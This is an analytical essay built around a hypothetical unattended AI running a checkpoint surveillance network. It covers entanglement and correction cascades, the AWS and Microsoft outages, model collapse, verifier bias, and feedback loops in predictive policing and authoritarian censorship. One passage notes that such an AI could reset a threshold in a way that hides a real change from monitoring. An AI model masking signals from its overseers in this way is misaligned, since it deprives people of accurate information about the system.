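*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, describes a problem it calls entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so a shift in one can change how much weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a training setting or the choice of data.

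Entanglement also links separate models. Suppose the checkpoint network flagged people only when two recognisers agreed, and each wrongly matched 1% of innocent travellers. If their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly flag 0.01% of innocent travellers. If retraining then halved one recogniser's error rate to 0.5%, but the other recogniser made all the same remaining errors, the pair would wrongly flag 0.5%. That is 50 times as many people, even though one recogniser has improved and the other has not changed.

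Ordinary code has dependencies too, but software can usually list them. If an agent renames a function, any code that still uses the old name stops with an error. But if a model's scores change meaning, the program that uses them keeps running because it still receives a number in the expected range.

### A better recogniser that makes the network worse

Suppose 100,000 people pass the checkpoints each day and ten of them are on the watch list. The recogniser gives each person a match score from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the risk model flags anyone who scores 80 or more, regardless of travel records. Scores are normally distributed around 85 for people on the list and around 50 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups.

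The monthly retraining moves the centres to 90 and 52.2. The gap between the groups grows from 35 points to 37.8, so the new recogniser separates them better. But the risk model still uses its old threshold.

| | Old recogniser, threshold 80 | New recogniser, threshold 80 | New recogniser, threshold 82.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged per day | 135 | 272 | 135 |
| Share of wanted people flagged | 69% | 84% | 78% |

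With the old threshold, the more accurate recogniser makes the network flag about 280 people a day instead of 142, and only one or two of the extra 138 are on the watch list. If the network has enough patrols for 150 dispatches a day and answers alerts in the order they arrive, the patrols will reach four or five wanted people a day, down from about seven.

Every component passes its own tests. The recogniser scores higher than before on its test photographs. The risk model's code has not changed, so it still gives the expected answers to its stored test cases, and the dispatch software still sends a patrol for every flag.

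An end-to-end test that runs a recorded day's pictures through the whole network would reveal the doubling, and software can run it without human help. Deciding whether the doubling is a fault is harder, because the count would also rise if the new recogniser found wanted people the old one had missed. The AI could reset the threshold to keep the count constant, which would work here but would hide a real increase in wanted travellers. Sculley and colleagues warn that retraining a model can invalidate a threshold set by hand, and they suggest having software choose a new one using validation data kept out of training. For the checkpoint network, that would require ground truth about which travellers were wanted.

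"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls an input that changes over time, such as another model's score, an unstable data dependency. Even correcting an error in such an input can do damage, because the model that uses it has probably adapted to the error. One precaution is to keep feeding the risk model scores from a frozen copy of the old recogniser until someone has checked the new one. But the frozen copy gradually goes out of date, and the network has to run both versions in the meantime.

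### Correction chains and unrecorded consumers

Some dependencies begin as quick repairs. Suppose low evening sun at the western gate makes the old recogniser score everyone five points too high. Instead of retraining it, the AI adds a small model that subtracts five points from evening scores at that gate. A later retraining fixes the sun problem, but the small model keeps subtracting five points. Even with the threshold reset to 82.2, the network now flags only 61% of wanted people there in the evening, down from 69% with the old recogniser. Without the correction, it would flag 78%.

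An automatic end-to-end test at that gate would therefore favour the old recogniser. Removing the correction alone would also make the results worse, because the scores would again be too high. The network improves only if the AI makes both changes together, so an AI that tests one change at a time could get stuck. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such add-on models a correction cascade, and the resulting trap an "improvement deadlock".

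Other dependencies go unrecorded. An agent deciding where patrols should wait might find daily match counts in the recogniser's log and use them. If it doesn't record this, an agent that later retrains the recogniser has no reason to check the patrol positions. Using the new scores, the first agent could then send patrols to whichever gates have the best lighting, which would also affect the data the network collects later. Sculley and colleagues call programs that use a model's output in this way "undeclared consumers". They recommend access controls, since engineers under deadline pressure will otherwise use whatever signal is most convenient.

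Removing code that seems redundant can also break a dependency. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a company that changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new ones as inputs to a model. A year later, someone removes the code that supplies the old numbers, which the model still needs for some products. An agent clearing redundant code from the checkpoint network could easily make the same mistake.

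*From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) lists the same problems (entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers) in systems where AI agents share memory or use each other's intermediate results. Like Sculley and colleagues' paper, it describes kinds of failure but doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Outages in a Google pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) classifies outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously turns incoming data into updated models. It considers whether machine learning was central to the cause of each outage, and whether the cause lay in spreading the work across many machines. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. About 70% therefore had causes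 outside machine learning. McGlohon, also a Google engineer, lists the usual ones as poorly checked releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

An unattended system would have to handle all of these as well as its models' mistakes. But the study probably undercounts entanglement, because it covers only failures that people noticed and investigated. A flag rate can double without causing an outage, because every program keeps running. According to McGlohon, such a decline is usually discovered when a model's developer notices worsening figures on a quality dashboard. The developer then adjusts the model by hand. Without safeguards, predictions get worse until users lose trust in them. Travellers at a checkpoint have no comparable way to get their complaints acted on.

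### The AWS outage of October 2025

Two recent failures at cloud companies show how faults can stay hidden in heavily automated systems. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon Web Services (AWS) products depend on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which programs finish.

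Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of another, the Enactor, put them into effect. The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
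3. The delayed Enactor overwrote the newer list with its own. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old list, which removed every address for the service and left the system in a state that blocked all further updates.

Each step made sense by itself, and AWS had used three Enactors to make the system more reliable. The automation could not repair the damage, so operators had to intervene. They also had to restore some of AWS's internal tools before they could continue. An AI maintaining the checkpoint network could have the same problem if it ran on the computers that had failed.

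The database was back within three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's rental servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to re-register them all. This took so long that requests expired and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service, and engineers turned off the automatic response.

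The failure in Northern Virginia also kept some customers around the world from logging in to Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, for about an hour and a half. Redshift looked up user groups through a service there, which AWS called a defect.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

The fault behind Microsoft's outage had been in production for more than three months. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), citing the company's preliminary report, traces it to a July update to the servers that route Microsoft 365 traffic. The update had passed its load tests and then run worldwide without trouble. Under heavy load, however, it made tasks on a server wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Servers with more processor cores suffered most, but the load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer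 cores.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that coincided on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The system could normally have handled this combination. This time servers began to fail, and the software automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

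Microsoft's ordinary rollback could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. In the checkpoint network, at least 260 changes would have followed such a fault within three months, and some of them might depend on it.

Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI or agents (Windows Central, *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, 2026), and AWS's account of its own outage does not mention AI-written code. Both companies have large engineering staffs, and their processes still missed these faults, so the outages are weak evidence that human review would keep such faults out of an unattended system. They are better evidence that people help with recovery, since engineers in both cases had to improvise after the automation failed. But these two cases cannot show how often automation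 succeeds, because companies rarely publish reports on failures it fixed by itself.

Government and business systems have similar problems. *Incidents in the news*, a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine outages reported over six days in November 2026. In one, a security patch slowed the US National Security Agency's classified internal network. In another, the backup site of the business software company Workday unexpectedly wrote to the company's live databases.

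### Whether AI could trace dependencies better than people

In a large company, one team often owns a model and another owns the program that uses its output, and Sculley and colleagues identify this division as a source of unannounced changes. A single AI maintaining the whole checkpoint network would have an advantage, because it could read all the code and logs before each change, list every program that uses the recogniser's scores, and keep that list up to date. Google already had a tool in 2015 that let engineers label data sources so that software could trace what depended on them.

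Such a list would probably have revealed the forgotten threshold and the patrol program, and it might have revealed Redshift's reliance on Virginia. It would have helped less with the race condition, which arose from timing between programs that AWS already knew were connected, or with Microsoft's bug, which appeared only under heavy load. An AI would have to test unusual timings and loads on realistic hardware to find those. It could run many more of these tests than people can, but it couldn't try every combination.

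Opinion on using AI to run live systems has shifted. Underwood (2020), a talk given with a Google colleague before today's AI agents existed, concluded that machine learning generally did not work well for this in practice. According to Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Boris Tane now argues that agents can do most on-call work, the job of responding when a live system fails. His claim is a judgement without a measured success rate behind it. OpenAI's figures from November are less encouraging about repairs, since its agents did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding.

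Tane would still have the agent call a person when it meets a new kind of problem, but in the checkpoint network it would have nobody to call. The queue of expiring requests at AWS was one such problem, and engineers had no procedure for it.

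## Model collapse when a system retrains on its own output

Even with sound code and a complete list of its dependencies, the checkpoint network could get worse each time it retrains. Retraining needs new examples with answers attached, and the network has no staff to supply them, so its easiest source is itself. It can label new pictures with its current recogniser, or train on artificial faces and travel records from a generative model (one that produces new examples resembling its training data). Either way, each version learns partly from the output of the version before.

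Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training models on the output of earlier models can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

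In the main experiment, researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopedia text and had it write a new data set of the same size. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. When later generations received none of the original text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) rose from 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a sentence about translation into more than 100 languages. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

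Researchers still accept the basic finding, but they now disagree about how often its conditions arise in practice. The risk of collapse depends largely on whether a system discards its old data and whether anything checks the new data.

### Three sources of error

The main source of error is finite sampling. A model's output is only a sample of what it could produce, so some information can be lost each time another model learns from it.

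Models can also be too simple for the data. If cars take about 40 minutes between two gates and lorries about 70, a model that fits a single bell curve to all trips will generate many 55-minute trips, though hardly any real trips take 55 minutes. On its own, this problem adds error only in the first generation, because the next model trains on data that already follows a single bell curve, which it can fit exactly.

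The last source of error is the training procedure, which may settle on a worse fit than the model is capable of, even with unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues note that these errors can partly cancel out but more often compound.

### A bell curve refitted to its own output

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see in a single bell curve. Suppose trips between two gates average 50 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes (a variance of 100). The AI fits a curve to *n* recorded trips, draws *n* artificial trips from that curve, discards the old trips and fits a new curve to the artificial ones.

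The usual method, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own average. That average lies closer to the sample than the true average does, so the result is slightly too small. The expected shortfall is the variance of the sample average, σ²/*n*:

expected variance after one refit = σ² − σ²/*n* = σ²(1 − 1/*n*)

expected variance after *g* refits = σ²(1 − 1/*n*)^*g*

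With 100 trips, each refit removes 1% of the remaining expected variance, so 37% of the original is left after 100 refits. At one refit a month, 100 refits take a little over eight years.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the shortfall and keeps the expected variance at 100, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because random errors multiply. A variance estimate that is 10% too high followed by one that is 10% too low leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most sequences of refits, but grows enough in a few to keep the average at 100. After 100 refits with 100 trips each, a typical sequence has about 36% of its variance left with the correction and 13% without it.

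This happens much more slowly with larger samples. With 10,000 trips per refit, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 refits. A busy checkpoint network could collect that many trips in a morning, so this form of collapse would hardly affect it.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Narrowing the curve reduces the share of rare cases most. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the average stays the same, trips that differ from the average by more than 10 minutes fall from 32% of the total to 10%. Trips that differ by more than 30 minutes fall from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

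When the data come in distinct types, a rare type can disappear in one round of retraining. Only 1 in 10,000 of the network's travellers is on the watch list. If the AI trains each new generative model on 10,000 artificial traveller records, a batch contains one wanted person on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. The next model would then never generate a wanted person, because it would have no example to learn from. A type of traveller ten times as common has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missing from a batch.

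*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that minority languages, dialects and viewpoints are often rare in training data. Generated content can easily overwhelm the little real data available for them. In the checkpoint network, the face recogniser could get worse at telling members of a small ethnic group apart while its average accuracy barely changed.

Image models can decline much faster than the bell curve. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of image generators, the first on 32,768 real pictures and each later one only on pictures from the one before. The first generator produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training pictures. The pictures had gathered into many tight clusters, but the whole collection still covered roughly the same range, so software that monitored only the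 overall spread could miss the decline. Shi and colleagues slowed it by choosing training pictures that were less similar to one another, which software can do by itself.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

All these examples discard the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it.

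Their mathematical case is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. In each generation, the previous model labels the same inputs, random noise is added to its labels, and a new model fits the result. This resembles a recogniser that labels pictures for its successor, because the inputs are real and only the answers come from a model. If *E* is the expected error of the first model, the error of model *g* is:

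replacing old data: *E* × *g*

adding to old data: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*g*²), which never exceeds 1.645*E*

The second sum stays small because each new batch is a smaller share of the training data than the last. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The table gives each error as a multiple of *E*, for one year and ten years of monthly retraining.

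| Training data for each new model | After 12 generations | After 120 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only, same amount each time | 12 | 120 |
| Latest model's output only, with the amount growing each time | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Original data plus the output of every model so far | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Real data only, as much as in the row above | 0.08 | 0.008 |

In the second row, without any original data, the error keeps growing slowly, so quantity alone does not stop it. In the third row, the error levels off, even though the original data make up less than 1% of the total after 120 generations.

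In experiments, small language models likewise got worse when they trained only on the latest output, but those that also kept the old data did as well as before or better. Face generators were a partial exception, because their error still rose when they kept the old pictures, though much more slowly. They still varied major features such as gender but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. A recogniser trained on such faces would have few examples of people who wear glasses.

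### Whether keeping old data prevents collapse or delays it

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used, and keeping the old data avoided collapse in each. For the bell curve, they proved that the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

With 100 trips per generation, this is 98%, whereas the expected variance under replacement with maximum likelihood would be 37% after 100 generations and still falling.

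Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with each run, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested models that train on a fixed-size random sample of it. Errors rose more than when models trained on all the data, but usually levelled off. The researchers conclude that collapse is unlikely on the internet, where real data keep arriving and developers filter out poor material.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. The linear example meets the earlier standard but not this one. After 120 generations, its error is only 1.64 times the first model's, but about 200 times that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

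*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related result, strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can make a model's performance level off, rather than decline, as its training set grows. *ForTIFAI* (2025) studies decline when fresh real data arrive in every round. In its experiments, the real share of the training set falls from 100% to 15% over six stages as generated data pile up. The paper measures how many rounds pass before performance drops below a set level.

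Much of this dispute is about definitions. For the checkpoint network, the looser standard matters more if conditions at the gates stay the same, because a bounded error means the recogniser keeps working about as well as it did at first. If conditions change, the stricter standard becomes relevant, because the network has to improve on new cases just to maintain its accuracy. The face experiments are another reason for caution, since they show some decline even by the looser standard.

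Synthetic data can also help. When Kazdan and colleagues trained a language model on 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones improved it. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse.

### Filtering the output before retraining

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They usually have a verifier, which may be a person, another model or an automatic check, reject the poor examples first. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what happens when a system repeats this many times. Each round has three steps:

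1. The current model generates examples.
2. The verifier compares each one with its own estimate of the right answer and rejects those that differ by more than a set tolerance.
3. A new model trains on the examples that remain.

In the short run, filtering can make the new model better than the old one. The old model makes random errors because it learned from limited data, and the verifier removes many of the examples that reflect them. But any systematic error in the verifier also affects which examples it keeps. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades, and the model converges on the verifier's estimate.

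A simplified example shows both effects. The network must estimate how many points a winter scarf takes off a match score. Its first estimate, based on a small sample, is typically off by three points in either direction. Each round uses enough synthetic data to make sampling noise negligible, and halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's. The table shows the model's typical error (root mean square) in points.

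| Verifier's error | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 points | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

With a verifier that is two points off, the model improves for two rounds, then gets slightly worse but stays better than it began. With one that is five points off, the model improves slightly in the first round and then suffers a lasting loss. An operator who tested only one round would approve all three verifiers.

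Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in an image generator that started with only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the best tenth of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real pictures, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without filtering, quality fell severely. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures gave smaller gains, and with the weakest ones, quality stopped improving early or declined.

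Most of the information behind this improvement came from the 60,000 real pictures behind the verifier, not from the generator itself. In a second experiment, on news summaries, the verifier ranked the model's output by similarity to human-written summaries. Both experiments show that a verifier can pass on real information, but neither shows that a system can create it by checking itself.

### Limits of a perfect verifier

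Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that always measures errors correctly. In their linear model, even this verifier helps only under certain conditions, including that the model's answers vary enough.

If a recogniser gives nearly the same answer every time, a strict verifier mostly keeps the cases the recogniser already gets right, such as clear pictures of uncovered faces. It rejects the recogniser's mistakes on people in scarves, so the next version learns little about recognising them. With more random variation in its answers, the recogniser sometimes gets a hard case right by chance, and the verifier keeps that example for the next version to learn from. Too much variation adds noise to the examples the verifier keeps.

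When the tolerance is small compared with this variation, each round of retraining shrinks the original error by at least a constant factor, until only a small error from sampling remains. With a large tolerance, progress is slow, and doubling the tolerance roughly quadruples the minimum number of rounds needed.

Filtering can also be too strict. If retraining updates only part of a model, a common way to save computing power, a very strict verifier can leave too few examples to average out the errors from the part that stays fixed. Sheen and Zhou also tested a model that scores how similar two sentences are, using human scores as the check. Its error was lowest with a moderately strict filter.

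### When the verifier is another unattended model

The verifier in the checkpoint network would probably be a second recogniser. Yi and colleagues' result implies that the first recogniser's long-run accuracy would then depend on the second's. If the second matches dark faces poorly at night, the first will tend to develop the same weakness, even if its original training data had none.

The verifier also needs maintenance. A frozen verifier goes out of date, like the frozen copy of the old recogniser, and pulls each new recogniser back towards old conditions. Retraining the verifier on the network's own output avoids that problem but removes the verifier's independence. Suppose a scarf really takes off 20 points, the recogniser's estimate is 17 and the verifier's is 27. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other every month, they converge on 22. The gap between them halves each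 month, so the monitoring software would record steady progress while the recogniser's estimate went from three points too low to two points too high. With other starting values, both could end up further from the truth than the recogniser began.

Two models trained on the same data may also share a bias from the start, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it. Similarly, a model that writes both a patch and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Some checks on code don't rely on a model's judgment, such as running the program to see if it crashes. There is no equally easy way to check whether two photographs show the same person. The network could read the chip in a traveller's identity card, but only if the traveller stops and presents a genuine one.

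### Which systems come close to pure replacement

Few systems discard all their real data on purpose. Kazdan and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic for the internet, since nobody deletes the web after training a model. Replacement is easier to imagine in a closed network with one operator. The city might limit how long it stores pictures, or the AI might find that pictures from the old cameras reduce accuracy on the new ones and delete the old pictures, along with the only labels that people ever checked.

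The network could prevent this without any staff by using a fixed software rule that permanently stores the original human-labelled data and reserves a share of every training set for it. The 10% in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is a plausible starting point, although it comes from a small language model. A reserved share is safer than a random sample of everything stored, in which the original data would fall below 1% within ten years if each month added as much data as the original set. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally irreversible, but an operator who kept the original data could train a new model from it.

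The network also receives about three million real pictures a month, so it has little need for artificial faces. If it trains on the real ones, the variety of faces won't shrink with each generation, and the danger is in the labels. Xie and Hu describe collapse as mainly a problem of generative models, and a recogniser that labels real pictures may behave differently. A linear model fitted to its predecessor's labels without added noise is identical to its predecessor, so its errors persist but don't grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention one exception, which comes from Mobahi and colleagues. When training penalises large weights, as it often does, a model that repeatedly learns from its own exact predictions eventually predicts zero for every input.

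A recogniser that keeps its original data and labels new pictures itself is therefore more likely to stagnate than to collapse. It would keep making its old mistakes and have no reliable way to learn the right answers for new cameras, new fashions or ageing faces.

Other parts of the network have better data. Cameras at both gates record how long each trip took, so a model of travel times gets new ground truth every day and doesn't need to train on its own output. Ground truth is harder to get for the risk model, because only a patrol stop shows whether a flag was right, and the risk model determines whom the patrols stop.

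## Enforcement data shaped by the system's own actions

The risk model would have problems even if the network never trained on its own output. The network chooses whom to stop, and people who notice its choices change their behaviour, so the records as a whole can give a false picture of the city even when each record is accurate.

### Outcomes known only for people who were stopped

Researchers call such data selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which cases have a known outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives hiring and parole as examples. An employer learns how well people work only after hiring them, and a parole board learns who reoffends only among the prisoners it released.

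With the old recogniser, the checkpoint network flagged 142 people a day, of whom seven were on the watch list. Three others on the list scored below 80 and passed through. If the AI labels everyone it didn't stop as innocent, the next risk model learns to score people like those three as safe. Excluding everyone it didn't stop from the training data would leave the model with nothing to learn from about them.

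Stopping some unflagged travellers at random would produce unbiased labels, but only about 3 in 100,000 of them are wanted, so 15 random stops a day would find one wanted person about every six years. Choosing those 15 from people who scored between 70 and 80 would find one about every two months, but it would miss someone whose disguise lowered their score to 50.

### Two districts with similar crime rates

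Predictive policing software sends patrols where past records suggest that crime will occur. Ensign and colleagues modelled it as an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day works as follows:

1. The software draws a ball at random, sends the only patrol to that district and puts the ball back.
2. The patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B.
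3. If it finds one, the software adds another ball of that district's colour.

The urn eventually sends all patrols to B, although a fair split would send only 52.4% (11/21) there. When patrols are split evenly, B produces 52.4% of the new records. Once B receives that share of patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and so on. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

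The proof describes only the long run. How fast the patrols concentrate depends heavily on how much old data the software keeps. The table shows B's average share, ignoring chance variation, if the checkpoint network sends out 150 patrols a day and starts with one month of evenly split records.

| Records that determine the patrols | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
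|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month's patrol records | 76% | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| All patrol records so far | 56% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| Latest month's patrol records and residents' reports, equally weighted | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Latest month's patrol records, corrected for where patrols went | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

As with model collapse, keeping old data slows the problem considerably. But old records go out of date, so an AI might discard them to keep up with changing conditions.

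Residents' reports help because they don't depend on where patrols go. In this example the reports remove most of the error, though Ensign and colleagues show that the error is larger when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crimes at the true rate, which is unlikely for political offences in a repressive state.

The correction in the last row discards a larger share of records from heavily patrolled places. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those found in B. With equal crime rates, 150 patrols would find 13.5 crimes in A and 1.5 in B on an average day, and the software would keep 1.35 from each. An unattended system could apply this correction, but only while every district still gets some patrols. Ensign and colleagues also warn that it might fail if the crimes patrols find don't reflect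 the true crime rates.

The researchers tested the correction on simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of drug use. A fair split between the two districts with the most recorded incidents would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. The urn sent all of them there when it used only crimes that patrols had found. Results from PredPol, a commercial policing program, varied widely across 300 simulated one-year runs. With the correction, both came close to the fair split, although PredPol's results were still noisy.

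### When repeated retraining settles down

The urn model assumes that patrols don't affect how much crime there is, but a forecast of crime may bring patrols that deter it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Its example is a bank that charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

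A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on that data returns the same model.

Suppose 100 wanted people a month would use the checkpoint network's northern gate if it had no patrols. The network sends patrols in proportion to the number of wanted people it predicts, and each person predicted keeps *k* real ones away:

wanted people at the gate = 100 − *k* × number predicted

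To keep the example simple, suppose the network can count them all correctly afterwards and uses each month's count as its next prediction.

| *k* | Month 1 prediction | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 63 | 69 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 91 | 18 | 84 | 53, after about three years |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Never settles |

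Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it has one clear minimum that moves only gradually as the data change). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Smaller steps can help. If the network moved its prediction only halfway towards each new count, the last row would settle at 50 in the second month. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that algorithms reach a form of stability, however the data respond, if they learn gradually and do nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done. The stable result, however, is a random mixture of all the versions used. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that this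 can require many deployments. Halving the remaining instability typically takes about four times as many deployments, which is slow for a network that retrains once a month.

A stable model can still serve the ruler badly. In the first row, the network correctly predicts 67 wanted people at the gate, but the other 33 may have taken a road without cameras. Once the urn sends every patrol to district B, a forecast that all recorded crime will occur there is always right. Software that compared forecasts with records would find no errors in either case.

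A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose odds shift towards whatever the model predicts. Retraining leads to a model that correctly predicts the odds it creates. A model that exaggerates the bias has a lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The researchers prove that the stable and lowest-error models are close together under conditions like those above.

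### What people stop saying

People under repression also hide their views for fear of punishment, so the data contain less information about dissent, and AI trained on them gets worse at finding it. Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The idea builds on the older "dictator's dilemma", in which repression can make a ruler less secure by reducing information about discontent. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace that dilemma to the economist Ronald Wintrobe.

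Yang tested the argument on Chinese censorship. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports that the data were 10 million posts from the social network Weibo, and that a Chinese company's model scored each one for political sensitivity. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* adds that the posts came from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. Yang could therefore treat them as fairly candid, simulate different amounts of self-censorship, and measure how well AI trained on the remaining data performed.

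The AI's accuracy at censorship fell as repression increased. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and wrote the kinds of posts that were missing from the training data. Adding more data from the self-censored source barely improved accuracy.

Suppose people used to criticise the government in ten ways, but fear has made them give up eight. Collecting ten times as many posts gives the censor more examples of the other two but still none of the eight. In a crisis, people use all ten again, but the model has learned to recognise only two.

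The experiment is a limited guide to real censorship. Yang simulated the self-censorship, and the correct answers came from another company's model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. The experiment also dates from 2023 or earlier, and by 2025 the Chinese Communist Party was using large language models to automate censorship, according to *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian research institute ASPI. These models learn from far more varied text than Weibo posts, so they may recognise criticism that nobody in China has dared to publish.

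### Data from freer countries

Yang's results support that objection. Adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, which China did not censor, made the AI significantly more accurate, though Pluralistic reports that it remained far less accurate than a model trained on the full uncensored data. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) likewise describes data from democracies as valuable for AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

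The supply of such data is uneven across languages. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, where the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. Propaganda also reaches models built elsewhere. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government control of the media already affects what these models write, through their training data.

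### Cameras, payments and travel records

Physical sensors, such as cameras that recognise faces, can collect data whether or not people speak candidly. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that transport networks and payment systems also feed data into Chinese surveillance. People can hide an opinion by staying silent, but avoiding every camera and electronic payment could make it hard to hold a job.

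Some evidence suggests that surveillance with sensors works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Local unrest led to more purchases, which in turn reduced later unrest. This seriously challenges any claim that bad data make AI useless for repression. But the study measured unrest rather than the accuracy of the AI, and the cameras may have deterred people who overestimated what the cameras could do. Human police were also available to act on the results.

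People can adapt to sensors too. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe people wearing masks, changing routes and leaving their phones at home, so that a model trained on last month's behaviour predicts this month's poorly. They argue that AI is much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at picking out unknown dissidents from millions of ordinary people.

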